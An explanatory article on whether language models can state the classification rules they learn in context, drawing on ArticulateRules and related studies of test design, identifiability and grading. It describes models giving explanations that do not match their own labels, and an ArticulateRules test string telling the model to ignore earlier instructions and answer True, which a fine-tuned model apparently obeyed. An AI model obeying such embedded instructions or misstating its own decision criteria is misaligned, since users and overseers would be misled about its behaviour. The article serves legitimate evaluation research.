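# When language models learn a classification rule from examples but state a different one

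## What is being compared: the true rule, the model's labels and the stated rule

In-context learning is a large language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt (its input text) without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. For example, a user might paste in twenty customer reviews, each labeled positive or negative, followed by one unlabeled review, and the model continues the text with a label. OpenAI's paper on its model GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), made this ability widely known. It compared prompts containing as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100, with prompts containing one or none, and found that larger models gained more from the examples. Dherin, Munn and colleagues write in *Learning without training* (2025) that the mechanism is still largely unknown. They show that,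 in the standard architecture, reading the examples has the same mathematical effect as slightly adjusting some of the weights, although the stored weights don't change. Fine-tuning, which *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) classes as in-weights learning, instead uses further training to write the rule into the weights, so the examples need not be in the prompt when someone later asks for the rule.

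A user can also ask the model for the rule behind the labels, and the answer may be wrong even where the labels are right. This matters to anyone who relies on a model's account of its own decisions. For example, a bank that asks a model for its criteria in screening loan applications gains little from a fluent answer if the model uses different criteria on the next application. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) point out in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* that a model's explanation may not match how it labels, because the model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text, as a likely continuation of the prompt.

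### The lizard task

*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) introduces ArticulateRules, a dataset of simple text-sorting rules. A small example from it illustrates the possible mismatches. The prompt begins with an instruction that some inputs match a pattern and are labeled True, the rest are labeled False, and the pattern is very simple and explainable in plain English. Strings of five words follow the instruction.

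| String | Label |
|---|---|
| dog cat lizard goat sheep | True |
| cat capybara dog bird koala | False |
| bird lizard elephant quokka sparrow | True |
| snake beetle emu dingo meerkat | left for the model to supply |

The right label for the last string is False, because the pattern is "contains the word lizard" and the string doesn't contain that word. This illustration has four lines, but the prompts in the in-context experiments held 64 examples. To get a rule instead of a label, the experimenters fill in the last label and ask the model for the most likely pattern behind all the labels. The model either writes an answer in its own words or picks from two options, "starts with the word lizard" and "contains the word lizard". The first option is wrong because neither of the True strings starts with that word.

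The task is artificial because on a familiar one, such as judging whether a news item is positive or negative, a model may need the examples only to recognise which task it faces. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab describes an experiment with 12 models on 16 classification and 10 multiple-choice datasets. Accuracy barely fell when the researchers replaced the labels in the prompt with random ones. The models had presumably seen those tasks in training and did not depend on the pairing of inputs and labels. Nobody could guess in advance that an experimenter had chosen lizards, so a model that sorts these strings correctly must have learned the rule from the examples.

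### Three rules to keep apart

The *true rule* is the rule the experimenter used to label the examples, here "contains the word lizard". The experimenter knows this rule exactly because they chose it, but people who use models for real decisions rarely know the true rule exactly.

The *stated rule* is the rule the model gives, or picks from a list, when asked how the examples are labelled. Giving or picking this rule is called *articulation*.

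The *rule in use* is the rule that best predicts the labels the model gives to new inputs. It describes only the model's behaviour, not what happens inside the model. An experimenter has to infer it, and a few labels are seldom enough. For example, the rule "contains the letter z" fits all four strings above as well as the true rule does, because "lizard" happens to be the only word with a z. A model that used this rule would label all four strings correctly but would wrongly label "zebra goat crow ant hen" True.

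Something similar happens with rules that models learn in training. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, a 2025 paper, examined 79 language models that had learned to turn statements into yes/no questions. In the training sentences, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gave the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different results for a sentence like "The boy who can swim has left", where the first yields "Can the boy who swim has left?" and the second yields the correct "Has the boy who can swim left?" Every model had a perfect score on sentences like those in training. On sentences where the rules give different results, the models fell into two clusters, one for each rule.

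More testing can rule out more candidate rules, but no finite set of tests can leave only one. Sherburn and colleagues note that a model could label every test string correctly and still be following "contains the word lizard or zyrpluk", where "zyrpluk" is an invented word that appears in no test string. That seems unlikely, but the labels don't exclude it. Calling "contains the word lizard" the rule in use therefore means that it predicts the model's labels over a wide range of strings and that nobody has found a better candidate.

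Two rules are *equivalent* if they give the same label to every possible input, even if they are worded differently. For example, "contains the word lizard" and "at least one of the words is lizard" are equivalent, so a model that states the second counts as having stated the first.

### How the rules can agree and disagree

With these terms the possible outcomes are easy to list. Suppose that the true rule is "contains the word lizard" throughout.

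| Case | Rule in use | Stated rule | Is the statement true? | Does it describe the labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and statement both right | contains "lizard" | contains "lizard" | yes | yes |
| Labels right, statement wrong | contains "lizard" | starts with "lizard" | no | no |
| Statement right, labels given by another rule | contains the letter z | contains "lizard" | yes | no |
| Both wrong, but in agreement | contains the letter z | contains the letter z | no | yes |

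All three rules can also differ, as when a model sorts by the letter z and states "starts with lizard".

People, like language models, can label examples correctly but state the wrong rule. Loo and colleagues cite psychological research on implicit learning, in which people learn rules they cannot put into words. Their sorting task comes from an earlier experiment with human participants, whose descriptions were generally much less specific than the rules they seemed to be applying.

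When a model states the true rule but labels by another, the problem is harder to catch. Someone who knows the true rule will find nothing wrong with the statement and will have no reason to expect errors until the model mislabels a string such as "zebra". A model that sorts by the letter z and says so is safer in one respect. Its stated rule and some of its labels are wrong, but its user can predict which strings it will mislabel.

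### Agreement with the truth and agreement with behaviour

Whether a stated rule is true and whether it describes the model's labels are separate questions. Comparing the stated rule with the experimenter's rule shows whether it is the true rule, even if the model has labelled nothing. Comparing it with the model's labels shows whether it describes the model's behaviour, even if the true rule is unknown or does not exist. For example, a model that ranks job applications by criteria nobody wrote down can still describe its ranking well or badly.

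The usual form of the question blurs this distinction. The question in the lizard prompt is about the pattern behind the prompt's labels, which the experimenter supplied. Taken literally, it is about the true rule, and a model could answer it by analysing the examples afresh, regardless of how it would label the next string. Sherburn and colleagues nonetheless want to know about the model's behaviour, and they call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes that behaviour on a wide enough range of new inputs, both ordinary and altered. To connect the two, they first look for rules on which the model already labels accurately. If the rule the model uses is equivalent to the true rule, a stated rule that matches one must also match the other.

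A model's labels are seldom perfect, and when they contain errors, the stated rule can match the true rule and the labels to different degrees. Suppose the model labels nine out of ten new strings correctly, and its stated rule also gives the correct label for nine of them. The stated rule predicts all ten of the model's labels if both errors fall on the same string, but only eight if they fall on different strings. So when the labels and the stated rule are each 90% accurate, their agreement with each other can be anywhere from 80% to 100%, and only a direct comparison can show what it is.

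Loo and colleagues made both comparisons for GPT-4, using 34 rules about coloured shapes that combined features with "and", "or", "not" and "either but not both". GPT-4's stated rules predicted 96.3% of its own labels, but after the last example its stated rule was equivalent to the true rule in only 44.1% of cases. The gap looks larger than it is because the first figure counts single labels and the second counts whole rules, so one misfit among the examples is enough to fail a rule. Even so, the first figure alone would not show that more than half of the final stated rules were wrong.

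In at least one setting, how well more recent models state rules is less closely tied to how well they perform than it is for people. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) uses text games with hidden rules and scores models separately on how well they state the rules and how efficiently they complete the tasks. Across 48 combinations of model and task, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.54, where 1 would mean an identical ordering, compared with 0.85 for human players. This evidence is indirect because the correlation shows that good statements and good play tend to occur together, but cannot establish whether any particular statement describes the moves a model made. Some successful play may have involved no rule at all, since a model can also complete a task by retrieving examples it has already seen.

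### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

The way a developer trains a model affects how one can ask it for a rule and what it means if the model fails to give one. *Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of testing base models for reasoning, describes the usual stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. A *base model* has had only this training. Post-training then teaches the model to follow requests. The developer may train it on instructions, and often also on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. The result is an *instruction-tuned model*, the kind used in most chat products.

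A *reasoning model* is trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. In *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral fine-tunes a pre-trained model on a mixture of short and long worked solutions, then applies reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, and finally trains it on preferences. Other reasoning models are trained in fewer stages. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) compares small Qwen2.5 models, including one trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning and another made by applying reinforcement learning to the base model.

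A base model can easily produce labels in the lizard task, because each label is simply the next word. Getting it to state a rule is harder, because it treats a question as text to continue and may continue it with another question instead of an answer. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) warns that a base model may not keep to the answer format shown in the examples. Of the ten models that Loo and colleagues tested on labelling, the most accurate overall was Gemma-7b, which they ran as a plain text-continuation model. It scored 79.5%, against 76.4% for GPT-4. But they used GPT-4 for the experiment on stated rules, partly because its training for conversation made it ready to explain itself. A base model that labels well but states no sensible rule may therefore lack the rule in any form it can express, or it may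 only lack practice in answering questions.

A reasoning model may write out a candidate rule before it gives any label, and the label may then follow from what it wrote. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* proposes to test whether this reasoning helps a model find rules from fewer examples but leaves it more certain of its answer than the examples justify.

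## How to show that a model has learned a rule

Before comparing a model's stated rule with its labels, a tester has to find out which rule predicts those labels. Some rival rules also fit every new input made the same way as the examples, so a high score on such inputs doesn't show which rule the model learned.

Suppose the true rule is again "contains the word lizard" and an experimenter writes a prompt with four examples. The experimenter labels "lizard stone river lamp chair" and "lizard cloud paper door spoon" True, and labels "table window grass silk coat" and "music bread candle road hill" False. At least five other rules give the same four labels.

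| Rival rule | Altered string | Label under the true rule | Label under the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| starts with "lizard" | stone lizard river lamp chair | True | False |
| contains any animal | stone horse river lamp chair | False | True |
| contains "lizard" in upper or lower case | stone LIZARD river lamp chair | False | True |
| contains the letters l-i-z-a-r-d in a row, even inside a longer word | stone lizards river lamp chair | False | True |
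| contains "lizard" and has exactly five words | stone lizard river | True | False |

In the table, the true rule requires the exact word in lower case, as in ArticulateRules. Each altered string separates one rival from the true rule, but a single answer may fit more than one rival. If a model labels the string with "LIZARD" True, it may be ignoring case or looking for any animal. Its label for the string with "horse" shows which.

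Testing a model on more strings like the four examples would not reveal whether it used any of these rival rules. If the experimenter put the word in random positions, a model that used "starts with lizard" would soon make mistakes, but a model that ignored case would not. Sherburn and colleagues built their ordinary strings from five lower-case words or numbers, so a model that ignored case could label all of them correctly. They found they needed altered strings to identify the rule.

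An *in-distribution* test uses new inputs made the same way as the examples. An *out-of-distribution* test uses inputs altered so that the true rule and a rival rule give different labels. Researchers often assume what *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) calls covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same. The tester therefore labels each altered string by applying the true rule again, and the correct label sometimes changes. Moving "lizard" to the end of a string leaves the label True, but replacing it with "gecko" makes the label False.

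### Choosing the rules and the number of examples

A usable rule must be one that the model can label by and a person can state in a sentence. Sherburn and colleagues also wanted rules that models of the time could state only some of the time, because we learn little from a test that every model passes or every model fails. For each model, they picked the three kinds of rule, out of 29, on which it labelled ordinary strings most accurately. This selection makes sense, since a wrong statement of a rule the model never learned is evidence only that it didn't learn the rule. But it also means that the results describe each model at its best, and that different models may have been tested on different rules.

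The prompt then needs enough examples to single out the rule and enough to get the model to follow it, which can take more. Sherburn and colleagues solved problems by hand and found that a person needed at least 16 ordinary examples, half of them True, to work out every rule. GPT-3's accuracy rose markedly up to 32 examples and then levelled off, so they never used fewer than 32. Other tasks may need more. de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, tested four models on nine formal tasks, such as deciding whether a binary string has an even number of zeros. In seven of the nine, average accuracy was highest with 50 or 100 examples, the two largest numbers tried.

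### Identifiability

Examples satisfy *identifiability* if they rule out every rule the tester is considering except the true one. Examples usually fail this condition because two attributes always vary together.

Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), who built the *HERO'S JOURNEY* text games, give a clear case. Each guardian in a game has a class and a role, and the player must work out which weapon defeats it. The hidden rule is that class determines the weapon's size and role determines its colour. Suppose the examples show only two guardians:

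- a ranger who is a prophet, beaten by a large red weapon
- a captain who is a chirurgeon, beaten by a short purple one.

Class and role change together in these two examples, so we can't tell what each one affects. "Ranger" might determine the weapon's size, its colour, both or neither. Suppose a third example shows that a large purple weapon beats a ranger who is a chirurgeon. Compared with the first two examples, changing only the role has changed only the colour, and changing only the class has changed only the size. A captain who is a prophet should therefore need a short red weapon.

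Zheng and colleagues state the condition as a property of a graph. Write the classes on one side of a page and the roles on the other, and draw a line for every combination that appears in the examples. For this kind of rule, the lines must join all the classes and roles into one connected network. The same condition applies to a game in which class and role each contribute a number and the weapon's size is the sum. Suppose the examples show these totals:

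| | prophet | berserker |
|---|---|---|
| ranger | 4 | 3 |
| merchant | not shown | 2 |

The berserker column shows that a merchant contributes one less than a ranger, so the missing total must be 3. Without the ranger–berserker example, the missing total could be anything. The player still can't tell how much a ranger contributes alone, because adding 1 to every class and subtracting 1 from every role leaves all the totals unchanged. This doesn't matter, because the remaining rules all give the same totals.

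The deduction works only because the player assumes the contributions add up. A rule that lists the three known cases and gives 7 for the fourth fits the examples equally well. Examples can therefore identify a rule only relative to a set of candidates, and a tester should say which candidates the examples exclude.

In the lizard task, ordinary strings cannot exclude candidate rules about case, spelling and word boundaries. Sherburn and colleagues therefore altered half of the examples in each prompt for their in-context experiments. For example, the string "stone LIZARD river lamp chair" with the label False excludes the rule that ignores case.

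Adding more ordinary examples does not replace choosing informative ones. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) and *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) both report an experiment that compared two pools of ten labelled examples for each of two tasks. Several plausible rules fitted the examples in one pool, while the examples in the other pointed more strongly to a single rule. Each prompt contained two, four or eight examples from one pool. Accuracy was higher with the more informative examples, and the gap generally grew with the number of examples. Some errors with the ambiguous examples may have occurred because the model learned a different rule that fitted those examples, rather than failing to learn one.

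However, altered examples can make a model less accurate. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed the inputs of examples while keeping each example a correct instance of the task. This could substantially lower accuracy on sentiment classification, logical reasoning and mathematical word problems, especially for smaller models and harder tasks, and when they changed more of the examples. So a prompt that in principle identifies the rule better may make the model label worse, and a tester has to measure accuracy again after adding altered examples.

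### What models do when two features fit equally well

When the examples fit more than one rule, which rule a model learns is not random. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) studied this in two versions of GPT-3, a base model and an instruction-tuned one. Each prompt contained 16 examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. In one case, all the examples labeled 1 were positive film reviews and all those labeled 0 were negative restaurant reviews, so the label could depend on sentiment or on subject.

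They then tested the model on 1,200 inputs where the two features disagree, such as positive restaurant reviews. The model's score on each candidate rule is the share of these inputs where its label matches the rule's. The two scores always add up to 100%, and 50% means no preference.

Both models strongly preferred sentiment to features such as the length of a review or its final punctuation mark. When the task involved a pair of texts, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the base model tended to use shallow features like shared words, while the instruction-tuned model tended to use the meaning. Neither showed a clear preference when classifying toxic comments.

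Si and colleagues also replaced eight of the 16 examples with ones that only the less usual feature could explain, so the usual feature gave the wrong label for those eight. This should have been enough to identify the intended feature, but the instruction-tuned model's score on the less usual feature rose only from 30.5% to 51.6%, averaged over tasks and features. Using label words that hinted at the intended feature, such as "short" and "long" in place of 0 and 1, raised the score slightly more.

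These models are several generations old, so the effect sizes may not carry over to newer ones. The result still shows why identifiability concerns only the examples. A model may use a rival rule even when the examples exclude it, so the tester has to check the model's labels on inputs where the two rules disagree. The result is also a reason to prefer rules about arbitrary words, because a model is less likely to start with a strong preference about them.

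### Which altered inputs to hold out

If the altered strings in the test have the same types of alteration as those in the prompt, a model can learn how to label each type separately. For instance, it might learn that strings with capital letters are False without learning that only the exact word counts. Sherburn and colleagues therefore kept the type of alteration being tested out of the prompt. Their dataset has 15 types, including misspelling a word, translating it and changing its position.

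Holding out a whole type of input can make the rule unidentifiable, because more than one rule may fit the remaining examples. If no example contains capitals, either label for "stone LIZARD river lamp chair" may fit. A model that answers True has not contradicted its prompt, but its answer still shows how it labels that input. The tester should then record "contains lizard in upper or lower case" as the better candidate for the rule the model is using.

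The altered strings should also include examples of both labels. One of the alterations in ArticulateRules replaces the string with an instruction to ignore earlier instructions and answer True. Sherburn and colleagues gave such inputs to a version of GPT-3 that they had fine-tuned on ordinary strings. It scored 100% for the rules "does not contain the word W" and "does not start with the word W", but no more than about 5% for any other rule tested. The model most likely obeyed the instruction, which gives the right label when the rule is about a word's absence. A tester who looked only at those two rules would have concluded that the model had learned them perfectly.

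Accuracy usually falls on unfamiliar inputs, by an amount that depends on the task and the prompt. De Wynter made five test sets for each task, one from the same distribution as the examples and four at increasing distances from it. Average accuracy fell with distance for all the main kinds of prompt. It fell more than three times as steeply when the prompt made the model write out intermediate steps as when it gave only examples, although results varied widely. Accuracy fell most steeply on the task of deciding whether one string is another written backwards.

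de Wynter reads this as evidence that in-context learning is a weak form of learning. The argument uses a strict definition, adapted from the theory of *probably approximately correct* learning: a learner has learned a task only if its error very probably stays below a set limit whatever distribution the new inputs come from. Under that definition, a model that labels ordinary lizard strings perfectly and fails on capitals has not learned the rule. The four models date from 2023 and 2024, and de Wynter left out reasoning models, conjecturing that they would do better but would still be brittle.

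A model's accuracy can fall on shifted inputs even when it uses the true rule. In the maze tasks, for example, a shifted input could be a maze of a different size, and a model may follow the right procedure but make more mistakes on a long path. The pattern of errors helps to distinguish such mistakes from the use of a rival rule. A rival rule produces errors on exactly the inputs where its answers differ from those of the true rule, while mistakes in following the true rule should become more common as inputs get harder.

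### What counts as chance

When two labels are equally common, a model that guesses gets 50% right on average. But if four-fifths of the altered strings are False, a model that always answers False gets 80% right, so the tester should balance the labels or compare the model's accuracy with that figure.

A model can also beat guessing without any general rule, by giving each new input the label of the most similar examples. A simple program that does this, called a nearest-neighbour classifier, is a more demanding baseline. On de Wynter's task of detecting a fixed sequence of letters in a longer string, the program scored 87%. The language models averaged 94% with their best prompt, 44 points above guessing but only 7 above the program. On the reversal task, the program scored 72% and the models averaged 61%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the program had a training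 set of 2,000 inputs and the prompts held at most 100 examples. A fairer baseline would give the program only the examples in the prompt.

When there are many possible answers, a model may copy one it has already seen. Zheng and colleagues calculate how often this would succeed. If the examples contain four different weapons, a player who picks one of them at random succeeds 25% of the time when the right one is among them and never when it is missing. Averaging over the test cases gives a chance level for copying, which can be well above the chance level for guessing among all possible weapons.

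### What a perfect score supports

Sherburn and colleagues settled on 32 problems per rule, after finding that 15 left too much uncertainty and that larger numbers would make the experiments expensive to repeat. Suppose that a model labels all 32 correctly. If its true accuracy on strings of this kind is p, and the strings are independent draws, the probability of a perfect score is p³². Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

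p = 0.05^(1/32) ≈ 0.911.

A model with a true accuracy below about 91% would label all 32 strings correctly less than 5% of the time, so a perfect score supports a true accuracy above about 91% at one-sided 95% confidence. With one mistake, the bound drops to about 86%. To support an accuracy above 99% at the same confidence, a model would have to label 299 strings without a mistake.

The usual practice of reporting a score with its standard error hides this uncertainty when every answer is correct, because the standard error is then zero. ArticulateRules lists perfect scores as 100.0 ± 0.0, although a model that errs one time in twenty could plausibly get all 32 answers right.

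The bound also allows for rules that differ from the true one on rare inputs. A model whose rule gives the wrong label for one string in a hundred will still get 32 out of 32 about 72% of the time. A model whose rule is wrong only on strings with capitals will always get a perfect score if the test has no such strings. The 91% figure applies only to the mixture of strings in the test, so a tester who wants the same assurance for each of 15 types of alteration needs 32 strings of each type, or 480 in all.

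Selecting the rules on which the model scored best weakens the bound further. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% on each of 29 rules. Its chance of a perfect score on any one rule is only 3.4%, but its chance of at least one perfect score among the 29 is about 64%. The tester can avoid this by choosing rules on one batch of strings and measuring accuracy on a fresh batch. Sherburn and colleagues chose rules by accuracy on ordinary strings and then tested them separately on altered strings, so this bias affects only the scores on ordinary strings.

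### How close is close enough

No finite test can exclude every rival rule, including "contains the word lizard or zyrpluk", so Sherburn and colleagues aim for a close approximation, such as at least 90% accuracy on types of alteration that the model has not seen. They think it is reasonable to expect such a model to be able to state the rule, because the rule predicts its labels over a wide range of inputs and fits in a simple English sentence.

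A model's labels can match the true rule imperfectly and still fit it better than they fit the rule the model states. Let e be the share of test strings on which the labels differ from the true rule, and d the share on which the stated rule differs from the true rule. The labels must then differ from the stated rule on at least d − e of the strings. If d is more than 2e, that share is greater than e, so the stated rule must describe the labels worse than the true rule does.

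Suppose half the strings contain "lizard" once, in a random position among the five words. The rule "starts with lizard" gives the wrong label for four-fifths of those, so d is 40%. If the model is 90% accurate, e is 10%, and its labels differ from "starts with lizard" on at least 30% of the strings. That rule therefore doesn't describe how the model labelled these strings, even if the model has a hidden exception about "zyrpluk".

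The approximation may be too coarse when two rules differ only slightly. If only 5% of the strings contain "LIZARD", a stated rule that ignores case differs from the true rule only on those strings, and a model with a 10% error rate might fit either rule better. We can find out which from its labels on those strings, but not from its overall accuracy.

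## How to ask for the rule and grade the answer

Once a tester knows which rule predicts a model's labels, the tester asks the model to state its rule and compares the two. How the tester asks can change the answer, and an answer in ordinary English needs a grader to judge whether it is right.

### Choosing a rule, writing it or coding it

The easiest answer to grade is a choice between two rules, as in the lizard task, because a program only has to check which option the model picked. But a model that guesses gets about half the questions right, so the tester needs to ask many. With 32 questions, a guessing model gets at least 21 right about 5.5% of the time and at least 22 right about 2.5% of the time. A score below 22 is weak evidence that the model did more than guess.

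Sherburn and colleagues warn that a model may also choose the correct option only because it most resembles the inputs. In one of their questions, the options are "repeats the word 'connect'" and "contains the word 'connect' or 'company'". If "connect" is common in the strings and "company" is rare, the first option looks more like the strings, and a model could pick it without noticing that "connect" has to appear twice. This shortcut is less useful when the options are "starts with lizard" and "contains lizard", because both name the same word.

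Even without the shortcut, checking two given rules against the examples is easier than finding a rule without help, so a correct choice shows at most that the model can recognise the rule. The format also can't reveal a rule that isn't one of the two options. If a model sorts by the letter z and neither option says so, it has to pick a rule it doesn't use.

A free-text question gives the model no options to choose from, so a guess is almost never right, and a model that uses an unexpected rule can state it. However, the answer depends on how well the model can put its rule into words, and the wording of the question matters more than it does with multiple choice. Loo and colleagues told GPT-4 to be concise, which may lead a model to leave out exceptions, and to make sure its rule fitted all the labels so far, which may lead it to add them. Zheng and colleagues asked which attributes matter,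 what they determine, and how, in enough detail that someone who had seen no examples could predict the answer for a new case.

Sherburn and colleagues note that a correct free-text answer may be only a likely continuation of the prompt. For example, a model could take a common phrase such as "contains the word" and add the most frequent word in the True strings. This would give the right answer for "contains the word lizard" but not for "does not start with the word lizard", so a test should include both kinds of rule.

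The tester can also ask for a short program that takes a string and returns True or False. A program leaves nothing for a grader to interpret and can label thousands of new strings in seconds. It also settles details that a sentence can leave open. In Python, `"lizard" in text` is true of a string containing "lizards", whereas `"lizard" in text.split()` is true only if "lizard" appears as a separate word. But an error in the program may be a programming error, since a model that knows the rule requires the separate word may still write the first version out of habit. The model may also write a program that stores the examples and looks up their labels, which gives the right label for every example without stating a rule.

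### Asking before the label, after it or separately

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, and everything it has written becomes part of the input for the next token. If one reply contains both a rule and a label, the one that comes first can influence the other.

Loo and colleagues had GPT-4 state its rule before labeling the next group of objects. The model could then read its own rule and apply it, so labels that match the rule may show only that it can follow a written instruction. It might use a different rule if asked only for labels. A tester can check this by also collecting labels from prompts that don't ask for a rule. Loo and colleagues had done so in an earlier experiment, and GPT-4's labels were somewhat less accurate when it stated a rule first.

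If the model gives the label first, the stated rule can't influence it, but the model can fit the rule to the label. Suppose a model labels "stone lizards river lamp chair" True by mistake. When asked why, it may say that the rule covers any word beginning with "lizard", even though it would have stated the correct rule if asked beforehand. Loo and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gave plausible explanations for whatever answer they had been instructed to choose. In one of their prompts, Zheng and colleagues required the answer before a brief explanation. This order suits a tester who mainly wants labels unaffected by the explanation.

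Asking in separate conversations prevents both kinds of influence. Sherburn and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues asked for the rule this way, with labelled examples in the prompt but none of the model's own answers. However, the model then has to work out the rule twice and may reach different results. This is more likely at a higher *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words. Sherburn and colleagues set it to zero for labels, which removes most of the randomness, while Loo and colleagues used 0.7. If a model states "contains lizard" six times out of ten and "starts with lizard" the other four, a single answer is misleading. The tester should use the same examples in both conversations and ask for the rule several times.

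In each ArticulateRules problem, the model gives either a label or a rule. Sherburn and colleagues therefore compare average scores on the two tasks for each kind of rule, such as "contains the word W", and don't check individual stated rules against the model's own labels for the same examples.

The order in which a reasoning model states its rule and its answer is weaker evidence of which it settled first, because it may have settled both in the working it wrote beforehand. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, tested three such models on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. The models gave the rule and the new grid in a single reply, separate from their working, so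 a match between the two doesn't show which the model settled first.

If the conversation contains the model's earlier labels, the model can describe them by rereading them, as any outsider could. Loo and colleagues avoided this problem by showing GPT-4 the correct labels for earlier groups instead of its own.

### Four measures

Let T(x) be the label that the true rule gives to an input x, M(x) the label that the model gives, and S(x) the label that the stated rule gives. Suppose there are m labelled examples in the prompt, n new test inputs, and k trials, each of which ends with one stated rule. Then:

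- label accuracy = (number of test inputs with M(x) = T(x)) / n
- fit to the examples = (number of examples with S(x) = T(x)) / m
- consistency = (number of test inputs with S(x) = M(x)) / n
- share of equivalent rules = (number of trials with S(x) = T(x) for every possible x) / k

Loo and colleagues call the second measure "likelihood" and the fourth "match rate". In statistics, "likelihood" usually means the probability of the data under a hypothesis, but here it means a percentage of labels.

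The fourth measure is the hardest to compute because it covers every possible input. Five-word strings from a vocabulary of 1,000 words give 10¹⁵ possibilities, too many to check one by one, so a tester has to compare the meanings of the two rules. Loo and colleagues' objects vary only in size, colour and shape, with three values each, which makes 27 kinds. A program could check all of them for rules about a single object's own features. Loo and colleagues used a looser test, counting a final rule as equivalent if it fitted all the labels seen so far. Each trial showed about 75 objects. If each object was drawn independently and every kind was equally likely, between one and two kinds would be missing on average, so a rule could pass the test and still be wrong about a missing kind.

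Whether two rules are equivalent also depends on which inputs are possible. When the true rule was "not circle", GPT-4 stated "triangle or rectangle". These are equivalent if the only shapes are circles, triangles and rectangles, but a hexagon would satisfy only the true rule.

### Three models and twenty strings

Suppose the true rule is "contains lizard" and the test has 20 strings. Five start with "lizard", five contain it later in the string, and ten don't contain it. The examples in the prompt have the same proportions.

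Model A labels strings by whether they contain "lizard", but states that the rule is whether they start with "lizard". All 20 of its labels are correct. Its stated rule predicts 15 of them, or 75%, because it gives the wrong label for the five strings where "lizard" appears later.

Model B labels strings by "starts with" but states the rule as "contains". It mislabels the same five strings, so its accuracy is 75%. Its stated rule is correct, but the model labels those five strings False where the rule gives True, so its consistency is also 75%.

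Model C labels by "starts with" and says so. Its accuracy is 75% and its consistency is 100%.

| | Labels by | States | Label accuracy | Fit to the examples | Consistency | Equivalent to the true rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | contains | starts with | 100% | 75% | 75% | no |
| Model B | starts with | contains | 75% | 100% | 75% | yes |
| Model C | starts with | starts with | 75% | 75% | 100% | no |

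No single column distinguishes all three models, but accuracy and consistency together do. B and C have the same accuracy, A and B have the same consistency, and A and C have the same fit and the same answer on equivalence.

Accuracy and fit also distinguish these three models, but they can't replace consistency. A fourth model could label by "starts with lizard" but state "contains lizard, but not as the first word". Its accuracy and fit would both be 75%, the same as Model C's. But its consistency would be 50%, because its stated rule wrongly predicts its labels for all ten strings that contain the word.

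Consistency also depends on the mix of test strings. If only one of the 20 strings had "lizard" after the first word, Model A's consistency would rise to 95%, even though its labeling and stated rule hadn't changed. So a tester should also report consistency separately for the strings on which the stated rule and the main alternative rules disagree. Model A's consistency is 0% on strings with "lizard" after the first word, however many there are.

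The figure also depends on how the grader reads the statement. Suppose Model A writes "strings that start with lizard are True". Read literally, this statement covers only five strings and is right about all of them. If the grader leaves out the rest, consistency is 100% instead of 75%. The usual reading is that every other string is False, and the tester should state this in the question or the grading instructions.

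### Grading by people, by models and by code

People can judge unfamiliar statements of a rule, but they are slow and have to agree on what counts as correct. Beger and colleagues sorted rules by hand into three main classes. A rule was "correct-intended" if it captured the idea behind the puzzle, "correct-unintended" if it fitted the demonstrations in some other way, and "incorrect" if it didn't fit them. They marked rules they couldn't confidently assess as unclear and missing ones as non-responsive.

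In one puzzle, the intended change was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties using the numbers representing colours in the text version of the grid, and remove the first two. This fitted every demonstration but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 stated a rule about which values were rarest and how they ranked as numbers, which fitted the demonstrations and happened to give the right answer. Beger and colleagues classed both rules as correct-unintended. A grader who checked only whether the rules fitted the demonstrations would have given both full marks, and checking the answer on one new grid would have caught only the first.

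A language model can grade many more statements than people can. Sherburn and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of rules and asked whether they were equivalent, with graded examples in the prompt. One example paired "does not start with the word 'coast'" with a much longer sentence about whether "coast" was the first word, and was marked as equivalent. This method compares the stated rule with the true rule and ignores the model's labels, so Model C would fail even though its statement describes its behaviour perfectly. Sherburn and colleagues did not want to fail such statements, so they themselves read 200 of the 480 from their in-context experiments.

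Zheng and colleagues had another model grade each statement against the correct rule, using a rubric that gave 2 points for the right structure, 1 for a partly right one and 0 for a wrong one. They told the judge to ignore differences in wording and to mark down answers that only listed cases from the examples. The correct rules in the rubric describe a structure, such as class and role each controlling a different property of the weapon, without giving the size that goes with each class. A statement can therefore earn full marks without being detailed enough to predict a single weapon, so the score can't be used to measure consistency.

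Converting a stated rule to code does allow predictions. Loo and colleagues had GPT-3.5 turn each of GPT-4's stated rules into a Python program, then reviewed the programs by hand and corrected them where necessary. For the 34 rules about an object's own features, they reviewed the programs for all 850 statements, one for each of 25 groups per rule. For 78 harder rules, which could depend on the other objects in a group, they reviewed every statement for a random 16 rules and only the final statement for the rest. The same program can then be run on the examples to measure fit and on new objects to measure consistency.

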